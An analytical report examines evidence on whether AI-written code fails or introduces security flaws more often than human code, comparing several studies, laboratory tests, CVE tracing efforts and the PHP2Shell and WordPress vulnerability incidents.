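| PRs per month | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Deployments per month | 100 | 120 | +20% |
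| **Failures per month** | **10** | **18** | **+80%** |
| Failures per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.75 | −25% |
| Failures per 100 PRs | 5 | 6 | +20% |
| Failures per 100 deployments | 10 | 15 | +50% |

A company that sells coding agents could truthfully advertise a 25% improvement, and one that sells monitoring software could warn of an 80% increase. The per-line figure is the easiest to make look better, because more verbose code lowers it without preventing any failures. The per-deployment figure rises partly because each deployment now contains more changes.

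This also happens in real data. As AI use grew at He and colleagues' company, PRs per developer rose to an estimated 1.8 times their earlier number and reverts per developer to 1.4 times, so reverts became a smaller share of PRs even though there were more of them. Failures per month matter most to a cloud service's customers. Failures per completed job would be more useful to a manager deciding whether to let an agent do a particular job, but hardly anyone can measure that because one job may take one PR or five.

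### How many changes a study needs

Most changes don't fail, so a study needs a lot of them to detect a modest difference. Suppose 5% of human changes fail and 6% of AI changes do. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real (the power). These two choices produce the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

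*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

Detecting a 20% increase in the failure rate, from 5% to 6%, requires about 8,150 changes in each group. A team that deploys 100 times a month would have to collect data for almost seven years before adopting AI and almost seven years after. If AI doubled the failure rate from 5% to 10%, about 430 changes in each group would be enough. A single team can therefore detect a doubling within months but is unlikely to detect a 20% increase, and not finding one is weak evidence that there is none.

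Hidden AI use greatly increases the number of changes a study needs. If half of the "human" changes are really AI changes, the study has to distinguish a 5.5% failure rate from a 6% one, which takes about 34,000 changes in each group. Rare failures require even larger samples. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage and AI raises that rate by a fifth, the study needs about 430,000 changes in each group. These figures assume that changes fail independently, but changes by the same team to the same service tend to fail together, so real studies need even more.

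Researchers who mine GitHub have samples this large, but with so much data, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Mao and colleagues found many statistically significant differences in structure between AI and human code, but judged most of them too small to matter in practice.

### Popular projects and critical ones

GitHub has hundreds of millions of projects, many of them homework or abandoned experiments, so researchers need to filter them. Most filter by stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Liu and colleagues started with 587,118 candidate projects and kept the 12,770 with at least 100 stars. Horikawa and colleagues also required 100, and Agarwal and colleagues required 10.

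Stars measure how much attention a project gets rather than how much other software depends on it. A collection of interview questions can have tens of thousands of stars even though no program would break if it disappeared. A small library that unpacks compressed files may have very few because most companies that rely on it got it as part of something else. Liu and colleagues also analyzed only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which leaves out the C code at the base of most operating systems and many encryption libraries.

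These studies therefore provide little direct evidence about critical components, and it is hard to guess how the results would differ for them. Maintainers of a critical library may review changes more strictly than those of a popular app and so catch more of an agent's mistakes, but any mistake they miss will reach far more users. Researchers could choose projects by how many others depend on them, since package registries (the services from which programmers download libraries) list what each package requires. AI World studied critical open-source projects, but it reported how much agents contributed, not how often their changes failed. The code that runs the large cloud services is mostly private, so outsiders can study it only if a company gives them access, as He and colleagues' company did.

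## Does an AI-written change contain more defects?

Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code has more or fewer defects than human code. CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted changes, while Mao and colleagues found about a quarter fewer warnings in AI code. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted, what they divided it by and which AI tools they studied.

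### More issues per pull request

CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source PRs, of which 320 showed signs of AI co-authorship and 150 did not. PRs with such signs averaged 10.83 issues each, and the others averaged 6.45. CodeRabbit counted anything a reviewer might object to as an issue, from a security hole to a badly named variable. It sorted the issues by its own taxonomy and presumably found them with the reviewing tool it sells.

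The gap was widest for minor faults. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI-assisted PRs, and formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. But style complaints cannot explain the whole difference, because logic and correctness errors were also 75% more common, and issues that CodeRabbit rated critical or major were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common.

Longer PRs might explain why CodeRabbit found more issues in the AI-assisted group, because it counted issues per PR. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-labelled PR was 1.6 times as long as the median for the others. If CodeRabbit's two groups differed by as much, and issues rise in proportion to length, length alone would account for nearly the whole gap. In Kraishan's data, however, the median PR from OpenAI's Codex was only 1.2 times as long as the median human one. At that ratio, AI-assisted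 PRs would still have about 40% more issues per line. CodeRabbit also reports that PRs with very many issues were much more common in the AI group, so the typical AI-assisted PR was probably closer to the typical human one than the averages suggest. On the other hand, any unmarked AI work among the 150 "human" PRs would have made the measured gap too small.

The same number appears in New Relic's 2026 report, which says that AI-generated code introduces "roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues" than human code. The figure appears to be CodeRabbit's, described differently. New Relic surveyed 200 managers and did not measure any code, and the only link beside the claim leads to CodeRabbit's study. The difference matters because runtime issues occur while a program is running, which would make the finding more serious.

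CodeRabbit, New Relic and Help Net Security describe the problems in AI-written code differently, but their claims all seem to rest on one count of 470 pull requests. CodeRabbit's announcement reports "issues", but the page that advertises its *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report* calls them "defects". New Relic described them as critical and said they occurred at runtime. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then credited New Relic's study with finding "close to twice as many".

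In New Relic's survey, 82% of the managers reported at least one production failure from AI-generated code in the past six months, but the survey gives no matching figure for human code. The managers compared the two directly only at review, where 94% rated AI-generated code higher in quality than human code. New Relic concludes that AI code looks good at review but runs badly in production. That may be right, but the failures could also come from the larger volume of code.

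### Fewer warnings and similar revert rates

Mao and colleagues ran CodeQL, a static analysis program, on code that programmers credited to AI and on older human code matched to it. CodeQL gave 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

Much of the overall difference comes from alerts about unused or ineffective code, which is harmless. These alerts made up 51.0% of the human total and 44.6% of the AI total. Without them, human code would have roughly 6.6 alerts per thousand lines and AI code 5.6, so AI code's advantage would shrink from 26% to about 16%. The human code came from mature projects, where unused or ineffective code may have built up over years.

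The averages also hide differences between languages. AI code had more alerts per line than human code in C, about as many in C# and JavaScript, and fewer in the other languages. High-risk alerts were more common in AI code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and less common in C++, Java and Python. The results for C matter most for shared infrastructure, because much of it depends on C code.

Mao and colleagues also followed the files for 90 days after each commit. Programmers changed the AI-assisted files more often than the human-written ones, and were slightly more likely to make a change described as a fix. AI code may contain faults that CodeQL misses, but the choice of human code could also explain the difference. The researchers deliberately took it from stable periods, when a project was neither growing nor shrinking much, and people probably change any file less often in such periods.

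Kraishan's comparison of what happened after merging is much larger than CodeRabbit's study. It covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from people, all in projects with more than 100 stars.

| Author | Share of PRs merged | Revert rate within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Human | 76% | 11.5% |
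| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. The Claude Code figure comes from 267 merged PRs, so its true rate could be well above or below the human rate.

The revert rates are imprecise because Kraishan counted a PR as reverted if someone later changed its most-edited file with a commit message that read like a revert. That commit might have undone someone else's work on the same file, which may be why even the human rate is so high. The comparison with Codex is also less reliable because many of the Codex PRs come from other projects, whose maintainers may have different habits. Kraishan took the human PRs from 810 projects that also had agent PRs, but those projects contained only 9,750 agent PRs in total, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex PRs in the revert comparison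 must come from elsewhere.

The table also shows that maintainers merged fewer than half of Copilot's PRs and just over half of Devin's, compared with three quarters of human PRs. Copilot's revert rate is close to the human rate, but it covers only the PRs that maintainers accepted.

Kraishan's result on follow-up work depends on the length of the PRs. Claude Code and human PRs had nearly the same number of later commits to their main file, but the median Claude Code PR was almost ten times as long, at 495 lines against 52. The median Claude Code PR therefore had only about a tenth as many later commits per 100 lines changed, at 0.5 against 5.3.

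Kraishan also searched the added lines for suspicious security patterns and found at least one in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception among the agents at 9.5%, though again its PRs were much longer. Agents wrote passwords and keys directly into the code less often than humans did. The search only matched text patterns, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit them.

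### Counting issues without a human comparison

Liu and colleagues analyzed 302,600 AI commits from 6,299 projects up to March 2026, far more AI code than any study above. They ran static analysis on each file before and after an AI commit and attributed any new issue to the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 new issues. The share of commits that introduced at least one ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

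Most of these issues would not make a program fail. Code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, made up 89.3% of the total, correctness issues 6.0%, and security issues 4.7%. The correctness issues came from only 1,650 commits, about 1 in 180, because a bad commit often repeated the same mistake many times. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged about 86% of the issues to be real.

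Some of the real defects were serious. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In another project, Devin added a request to an outside search service with no time limit, and the line was still there more than a year later. If the search service stops responding, the program may wait forever. This is the same kind of latent defect as the two-second wait in the storage service. Static analysis can detect a missing time limit, but it would not have caught the two-second wait, because two seconds is a valid setting.

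Liu and colleagues had no human baseline and deliberately avoided comparing AI code with human code, so their figures don't show that AI code is worse. Every tool in the study would do worse than people if people introduced an issue in 6% of their commits, but better if the human rate were 20%.

The finding that 22.7% of the issues survived to the latest version of the code has the same limitation. Earlier research, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that code smells persist in human code too. Their most useful comparison is between the issues AI commits introduced and the issues they fixed. AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This suggests that AI tools are better at tidying code than at reasoning about how a program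 behaves, although human programmers who add features might show the same pattern.

### Giving people and models the same task

In all of these studies, people chose which work to give to AI. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, removed that choice. They collected 787,562 functions (short, named pieces of a program) that people had written for public projects. They gave three AI models each function's opening line and its docstring, a programmer's description of what the function does, and had each model write its own version. They then ran static analysis on all the versions and counted the functions with at least one defect warning.

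| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 34% | 46% |
| OpenAI model | 39% | 35% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% | 46% |

Even on identical tasks, the result depends on the model and the language. Code from Qwen's model had the most warnings in Python and the fewest in Java. Code from DeepSeek's model had twice the human rate in Java and almost the human rate in C.

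A single rule can also change the ranking. In Python, nearly half of the warnings about human code came from one rule, which flags code that uses a part of another component that its author marked as internal. Programmers often do this on purpose. Human code has more warnings than DeepSeek's when that rule is included, but fewer when it is left out. Many of DeepSeek's warnings in Java were similarly mild, such as those about print statements left over from testing.

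The choice between counting warnings per function and per line matters just as much. The models wrote functions about half as long as the human ones. In C, OpenAI's model produced 15% fewer warnings than people for the same tasks. Dividing by the approximate number of lines reverses the result, with about 47 warnings per thousand lines for the model and 30 for people. The count per function is more relevant to someone who needs the function, provided both versions do the same job.

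Warning counts may not show whether AI-written code has more defects. Improta and colleagues did not test whether the AI versions worked, and they think the models' functions were short partly because they left out error handling and unusual cases. A function that omits a necessary check can get fewer warnings than one that includes it clumsily, which biases the comparison toward the AI versions. There is also a bias toward the human versions, because they had been through whatever testing and review their projects required, while the AI versions were uncorrected first attempts. Nobody has measured how large either bias is.

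### Newer models

The models in the main comparison are old. For Python and Java, the OpenAI model was GPT-3.5-turbo, from the first months of ChatGPT. Improta and colleagues therefore also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. They drew the tasks from those on which at least two of the older models had each produced three or more warnings.

Opus 4.8's 600 functions had 933 defect warnings in total, about the same as the 947 in the human versions. It had at least one warning on 63.0% of the Python tasks, compared with 62.0% for people. The figures were 64.5% and 57.5% in Java, and 68.5% and 72.0% in C. With 200 tasks per language, chance could explain gaps of this size. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so its warning count was not held down by much shorter code. It did worse on security, with warnings on 30.2% of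 tasks compared with 22.7% for people.

Opus 4.8 is the newest model in any of these comparisons, but newer ones have come out since. The test also differs from how people now use such models. Opus 4.8 had one attempt at each function and could not run tests, read the rest of the project or correct itself. A coding agent normally does all of these, so one built on the same model might make fewer mistakes per function. But it would also take on larger jobs, where mistakes can also arise between functions.

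### Why the results differ

The table puts the results side by side.

| Study | Code | Measure | AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Open-source PRs, published December 2025 | Issues per PR | 68% more |
| Mao and colleagues | Code credited to AI up to December 2025, and older human code | Alerts per 1,000 lines | 26% fewer |
| Kraishan | PRs merged after opening in December 2024 to July 2025 | Revert rate within 90 days | 47% lower (Codex) to 26% higher (Devin) |
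| Improta and colleagues | Functions written from the same description, mostly by older models | Share of functions with a defect warning | 30% lower to twice as high |
| Liu and colleagues | AI commits up to March 2026 | Share of commits that add an issue | Not compared |

Results vary widely between AI tools within a single study, so the choice of tool matters, but no tool is the most reliable by every measure. Devin introduced the fewest static analysis issues per commit of the five tools in Liu and colleagues' data, at 0.89, but had the highest revert rate in Kraishan's data. Perhaps Devin writes clean code that does the wrong thing, or perhaps its users give it work that they later abandon. A buyer who chose a tool by its static analysis results could therefore end up with the one whose changes developers undo most often.

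Programming language explains part of the spread, and some results agree when they are expressed per line of code. Mao and colleagues found more alerts per line in AI-written C, as did Improta and colleagues for all three of their models. In Python, both teams found fewer per line, either for OpenAI's models or for a sample in which ChatGPT was common. They disagree on Java, where Mao and colleagues found fewer alerts in AI code, but the warning counts from Improta and colleagues imply more per line for ChatGPT. The two teams used different analysis programs with different rules, which could explain the disagreement.

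The size of a change affects nearly every comparison. It could explain anywhere from a third of CodeRabbit's gap to almost all of it, and it explains nearly all of Claude Code's apparent advantage in follow-up work. The effect of the task is harder to judge because only Improta and colleagues held it constant. Their results still vary widely, so differences in task cannot explain all of the variation.

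The measures differ most importantly in what they detect. CodeRabbit counts objections to a proposed change, many of which reviewers would deal with before merging. Static analysis finds known bad patterns, and a revert shows that someone decided to undo a merged change. A change can do badly on the first two measures and still not be reverted. This may be why the revert evidence is generally the most favourable to AI, including at the company He and colleagues studied, where the revert rate stayed flat as output doubled. None of the studies counted confirmed failures in production.

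The 1.7 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much more often an AI-written change fails. For merged open-source code from 2025, the evidence is consistent with AI-written changes failing more or less often than human-written ones, depending on the tool, and gives little support for a large average gap. It supports fewer conclusions about proposals that reviewers never accepted, and very few about the agents of late 2026.

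Several studies found weaknesses in how AI-written code handles errors. CodeRabbit found gaps in error handling nearly twice as often in AI-assisted PRs as in others. Mao and colleagues found that problems with exceptions (the signals a program raises when something goes wrong) made up a larger share of the alerts for AI code than for human code. In Liu and colleagues' data, the most common issue was code that catches every possible error without distinguishing between them. In one case, Claude Code wrote a function for a web-archiving program that ignored any failure to load a file and carried on, which is the error masking that Harding complains about. In Python, however, Improta and colleagues found 13,157 warnings about poor checks for unusual conditions in human code and only 1,539 in ChatGPT's.

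### What would settle the question

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial in working projects. Maintainers would list real tasks, and a random draw would assign each one to either a programmer working without AI or a current coding agent. This would prevent either group from being given the easier tasks, and researchers would know who wrote each change. GitHub's 2024 trial with Copilot used random assignment, but it tested only one small task with an older version of the tool, so it is mainly of historical interest.

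The researchers would need to keep every attempt, including those that reviewers rejected, and record which defects reviewers caught and which reached users. They would also have to follow the merged changes for at least a year, so that latent defects have time to cause failures. Someone who did not know who or what wrote each change would trace each later failure to the change that caused it. The main result would be the number of confirmed defects per completed task, not per line.

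Such a trial could test CodeRabbit's ratio with fairly few tasks. If 5% of human changes cause a failure and AI changes fail 1.7 times as often, the AI rate is 8.5%. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 800 tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large cloud company could probably complete that many in weeks. Detecting a 20% increase would take about ten times as many, so several companies would probably need to pool their results.

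Until someone runs that trial, researchers could improve on the existing studies with little effort. Anyone could rerun Kraishan's published code on PRs from late 2026. A repeat should draw human and agent PRs from the same projects and compare them both overall and at similar lengths. Someone should also read a few hundred of the reverts to see how many removed a defect and how many were made only because plans changed. Improta and colleagues have published 27,346 of their hardest tasks with the human answers, so developers can run the same test on newer models that was run on Opus 4.8. The quickest improvement would be for CodeRabbit to publish the number of lines in each of its 470 PRs, which would show how much of the 1.7 ratio is due to length.

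## Does AI add security flaws faster than it removes them?

Nobody knows yet, because researchers have counted only some of the flaws that AI adds and removes. By March 2026, they had traced fewer than a hundred catalogued vulnerabilities to AI-written code. AI also helps researchers find flaws in existing software, but a flaw is removed only after the maintainers publish a fix and the people who run the software install it. Later in 2026, AI helped find serious old flaws in WordPress and in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. So far, these discoveries have affected shared infrastructure more visibly than the flaws AI has added.

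### Laboratory tests

Most of the alarming figures about AI and security come from laboratory tests. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues gave an early version of GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios, and about 40% of its suggestions contained a vulnerability, according to *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). That version is no longer in use, but the security company Veracode got a similar result in a later test, with vulnerabilities in 45% of tasks.

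Blain and Noiseux ran a larger test in early 2026. They wrote 500 prompts for jobs where security matters, such as storing passwords or allocating memory, and gave them to seven models. Their analysis tool found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 pieces of code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 48.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest, at 62.4%. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes the tool, so they gain if other tools look inadequate.

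The tool first searches for suspicious patterns. It then passes the arithmetic to Z3, a program that looks for an input that would make a calculation go wrong. One pattern that came from all seven models was a line of C that reserves memory for a list of *n* whole numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the program asks for 4 × *n* bytes. If the computer does this sum in 32 bits, it can count only to 2³² − 1 before it starts again from zero. Z3 looks for a value of *n* that takes the sum past that limit, such as 2³⁰ + 1:

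4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program reserves 4 bytes and then tries to write more than a billion numbers into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten may be able to take over the program. A careful programmer would check the size of *n* first.

Z3 found a dangerous input for 1,055 of the 3,500 pieces of code, or 30%. The rest of the 55.8% depends on pattern matching alone. Even the 30% is less certain than "proven" suggests, because Z3 can show that a dangerous value of *n* exists but not that an attacker can supply it. Blain and Noiseux also assumed 32-bit arithmetic, while most servers now do this calculation in 64 bits, where no 32-bit value of *n* is large enough to make it wrap. They tested seven selected findings, and six caused a real crash or let an attack through.

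Two smaller experiments by Blain and Noiseux are more useful to programmers. When they told five models to follow good security practice, the share of vulnerable code fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. But when they asked the models for a security review of 89 proven vulnerabilities in the models' own code, the models recognised 70. A separate review step may therefore help more than a request for secure code. How much more depends on how often the models would wrongly flag sound code, since a model that called everything vulnerable would have recognised all 89.

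None of the seven models was among the strongest available. The Claude model, for example, was the small Haiku 4.5. Newer models may do better, although in the test by Improta and colleagues, code from Claude Opus 4.8 still drew security warnings on more tasks than code from human programmers did.

### Why a test score is not a rate for deployed code

The 55.8% figure is an average over five kinds of prompt, with 100 prompts of each kind:

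| Kind of prompt | Share of code with a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

If Blain and Noiseux had written 300 cryptography prompts and 50 of each other kind, the same models would have averaged about 40%. The average depends on the mix of prompts, which the researchers chose to cover risky tasks, not to match programmers' everyday work.

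Most code offers fewer chances to make such mistakes. For example, a company's AI tool might write 1,000 functions, of which 20 do jobs like the ones in the test and 980 do safer work such as formatting dates. If 56% of the risky functions and 1% of the others contain a vulnerability, the company has about 21 vulnerable functions, or 2.1%. These invented numbers show how a model can fail more than half of a security test and still write mostly sound code. The 21 vulnerable functions could still do serious damage, and about half of them are among the 20 that an attacker would probably examine first.

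Blain and Noiseux gave the models one attempt and no review, as Improta and colleagues did, and had no human comparison group. They suspect that the models learned the unsafe memory pattern from public C code, which mostly leaves out the same check. If so, many human programmers would have failed those prompts too. An earlier user study that they cite, by Perry and colleagues (2023), compared people with and without an AI assistant, though it was done several generations of models ago. The people with the assistant wrote more vulnerabilities and were more confident in their code.

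Laboratory tests are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts, or one company's model from year to year.

### Security alerts in real projects

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, started with 33,596 pull requests (PRs) that agents had proposed to real projects in 2024 and 2025. This set is the same size as Kraishan's and comes from the same five agents. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out 675 PRs that concerned security, then ran Semgrep, a static analysis program, on each project before and after the change. Of the 675 PRs, 104 (15.4%) added at least one security alert.

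It's worrying that agents introduced new alerts while working on security, but the rate is weak evidence about agents' code in general. Security work involves passwords, user input and file access, where any programmer is more likely to trigger an alert. Rabbi and colleagues also had no human PRs to compare with. Kraishan compared agents' PRs with people's and found suspicious patterns less often in the agents' PRs.

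A few kinds of weakness made up most of the alerts. More than a third concerned inefficient regular expressions, which are text-search patterns that a programmer might use to check that an email address looks valid. If the pattern is badly designed, carefully chosen text can keep the server busy for minutes, so an attacker can cause an outage without breaking in. The next most common weakness was commands built unsafely from user input, followed by file paths that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. One PR accounted for 109 of the 853 alerts, and the maintainers rejected it.

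All studies of this kind may miss the memory flaws found in the laboratory. Blain and Noiseux ran six common analysis tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, on code with 90 flaws that the Z3 solver had proven, and the tools caught 2 of them. Mao and colleagues also used CodeQL to compare AI and human code. Flaws that the tools miss would go uncounted in both kinds of code, so the measured ratio between them could be too high or too low.

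### Tracing CVEs to AI-written code

A CVE number is stronger evidence than an alert, because someone has reported a specific vulnerability and had it catalogued. The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech has been trying since May 2025 to identify which of these vulnerabilities began in AI-written code.

If a CVE describes a way to log in to a chat program without a password, the lab's software first finds the commit that fixed the flaw and the lines it replaced. It then uses git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from. Finally, it checks that earlier commit for more than 15 signatures of AI tools, such as a bot's email address or a co-author line, according to AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*.

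Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the lab counted 6 such CVEs in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, listed 78 from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. AI use has grown a lot since then, so the total is probably much higher now.

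The 78 CVEs came from 46,831 security advisories, or about 1 in 600. The true share is certainly larger. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without a fix there are no replaced lines to trace. Many AI commits have also lost the marks that identify them as AI-written. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. AI seems to have written much of OpenClaw, but the lab could confirm AI's part in only about 20 of its more than 300 advisories. Zhao estimated that the real total was 5 to 10 times the detected one, which would be roughly 390 to 780 CVEs, or 0.8% to 1.7% of the advisories.

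The method can also attribute flaws to AI wrongly. Git blame shows who last changed a line, so an agent that only reformatted code containing an old flaw would appear to have introduced it. The lab has an AI model, GPT-5.4, check each case, but warns on the dashboard that errors remain.

The CVE count rose nearly sixfold in two months, from 6 to 35, but the amount of AI-written code was rising almost as fast. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* scanned, the AI-attributed share of commits roughly quadrupled in the three months to March. Given how small the numbers are, more AI-written code could explain most of the increase in CVEs without any change in the code's quality. One project, OpenClaw, also had a large influence, accounting for five of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on the dashboard.

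AI-written code accounted for 6.7% of those projects' commits in March and under 2% of CVEs, but this doesn't show that it is unusually safe either. Most vulnerabilities reported this year are in code from earlier years, when AI wrote little code. AI's share of CVEs would therefore lag behind its share of new code even if AI-written and human-written code were equally secure. Much AI-written code is also in small projects where nobody looks for vulnerabilities.

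Few of the recent entries concern software that many other products depend on. The clearest exception is wolfSSL, an encryption library in which the lab attributed a flaw to the coding agent Devin. An attacker would need physical access to the chip to exploit it, and the lab rated the flaw medium severity.

### The same flaw in many projects

If millions of programmers use the same few models, a mistake that one model often makes could put the same flaw into thousands of projects. An attacker who learned to exploit the flaw in one project could then exploit it in the others.

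There is some evidence that models repeat the same flaws. All seven models in Blain and Noiseux's test wrote the unsafe memory line, and none wrote the safe version consistently. In the pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues examined, six kinds of weakness made up about 80% of the alerts. But human programmers also repeat a few kinds of mistake, and two projects with the same kind of weakness may be open to completely different attacks. Neither study looked for direct evidence, which would be nearly identical vulnerable code in many unrelated projects, all traced to one model. The danger is therefore plausible but unproven.

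If a model wrote the same flaw separately into 10,000 projects, the flaw would be harder to repair than one in a shared library. A library's maintainers can publish one fix for everyone, whereas the maintainers of each project would have to find and fix their own copy, and many of those projects would have no active maintainer.

### PHP2Shell

The best-known flaws that AI has helped to find are two in PHP itself, which researchers named PHP2Shell. PHP is a component of the first kind, with a single group of maintainers and an enormous number of users. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a website's server without logging in, even if the website's own code was perfect.

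One of them involved PHP's limit on how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was preparing some internal data, PHP could leave the data unfinished and later treat it as complete, which corrupted memory, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security company Calif, which found the new flaws, traces their history to a related memory-limit flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser discovered in 2004 (*A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*).

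An outside audit, rather than AI, found the memory-limit flaw in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP team could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking existing websites or required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team was small and knew of no way to use the flaw to run code, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

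In August 2026, Calif audited PHP with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI paid for the audit. The researchers found security flaws and built working attacks that showed the flaws were dangerous, as Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Google's security company Wiz found the same flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The maintainers already knew about one of the flaws, so AI's main contribution in that case was to show how urgent the repair was.

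OpenAI, which sells the model, presented the case as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif's researchers were more modest, saying that they had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

The researchers and maintainers planned to keep the flaws secret until 22 October, when everyone could install the fix at once. Details leaked on 20 October, and PHP released its emergency versions the next day, as The Hacker News reported. Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, had already shipped fixes. The PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the agreement (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified acting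 early, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) disputes this.

Amazon later found that someone had tried on 17 October to attack one of its honeypots, which are decoy servers for attracting attackers. So someone other than the researchers probably knew about the flaws before the fix, although Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

The cybersecurity agencies of the EU and Britain advised taking systems offline, and on 21 October companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites without waiting for the patch. Some Wikipedia services also closed until engineers had patched them, according to Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026). Users of these sites had an outage even though nothing had failed and, in most cases, nobody had attacked. Even after the release, operators spent the day working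 out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

The feared wave of attacks did not come, although a honeypot recorded a successful attack within days. Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts. In the most serious known campaign, attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, according to a report quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). One explanation for the small number of attacks, which Tsai also quotes, is that the attack needs memory to be arranged in a particular way, and on a busy server other visitors' requests keep rearranging it.

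Because there were few attacks, people argued about whether the shutdowns had been necessary. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses this question, which is hard to settle because prompt patching and the shutdowns may be partly why so few attacks succeeded. On the morning of 21 October, operators knew that details had leaked but didn't know how difficult the attack would be in practice. It was reasonable to take a site with sensitive data offline for a few hours. The case for closing a site with nothing worth stealing was weaker, though attackers could also have used its server against others.

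### Counting fixes

Announcements about AI and security often give the number of flaws found, but Sabin notes that many AI-generated reports have turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms. Even a correctly reported flaw remains until someone fixes it. PHP's maintainers knew about one of the PHP2Shell flaws for about two years before they fixed it. Choosing a safe repair delayed them, and AI had not yet made that much easier.

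In July 2026 Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used AI to find a way to take over sites running WordPress, which runs many of the websites built on PHP, without a password. The search cost about $25, according to the security company Pixee (2026), while Searchlight estimated that a human researcher would have needed weeks to months. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress released fixes on 17 July and forced automatic updates on the affected versions. Many sites updated quickly, but Searchlight says millions remained vulnerable.

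Agents also write some of the security fixes. Maintainers merged 354 of the 675 security-related agent PRs that Rabbi and colleagues studied. Not all of the merged PRs fixed a real vulnerability, and some introduced new alerts. Liu and colleagues came closest to answering the question directly, finding that AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Taken alone, this finding suggests that AI adds flaws faster than it removes them.

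However, the count leaves out too much to settle the question. It has no human comparison, and it excludes flaws that a person fixed after AI found them, as happened with PHP. It also weights every issue equally, so a careless line in a hobby project counts as much as a flaw that exposes most of the web.

CVE counts can miss fixes too. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes another PHP flaw, 21 years old, that the company found by giving Claude about 20 past advisories to learn from. PHP's developers had decided in 2017 to fix memory bugs of this class without treating them as vulnerabilities or giving them CVE numbers, so a serious flaw could be fixed without appearing in the counts.

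### Why discovery raises the risk before lowering it

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program's code before and after the fix, then work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes this faster. After the WordPress release, the security company watchTowr reproduced one of the flaws within minutes. Its honeypots then logged tens of thousands of attempted attacks, and attackers created more than 100 accounts on them to keep their access, according to Pixee. Searchlight had held back its full description to give operators a weekend to update, and published it only after others released working attacks.

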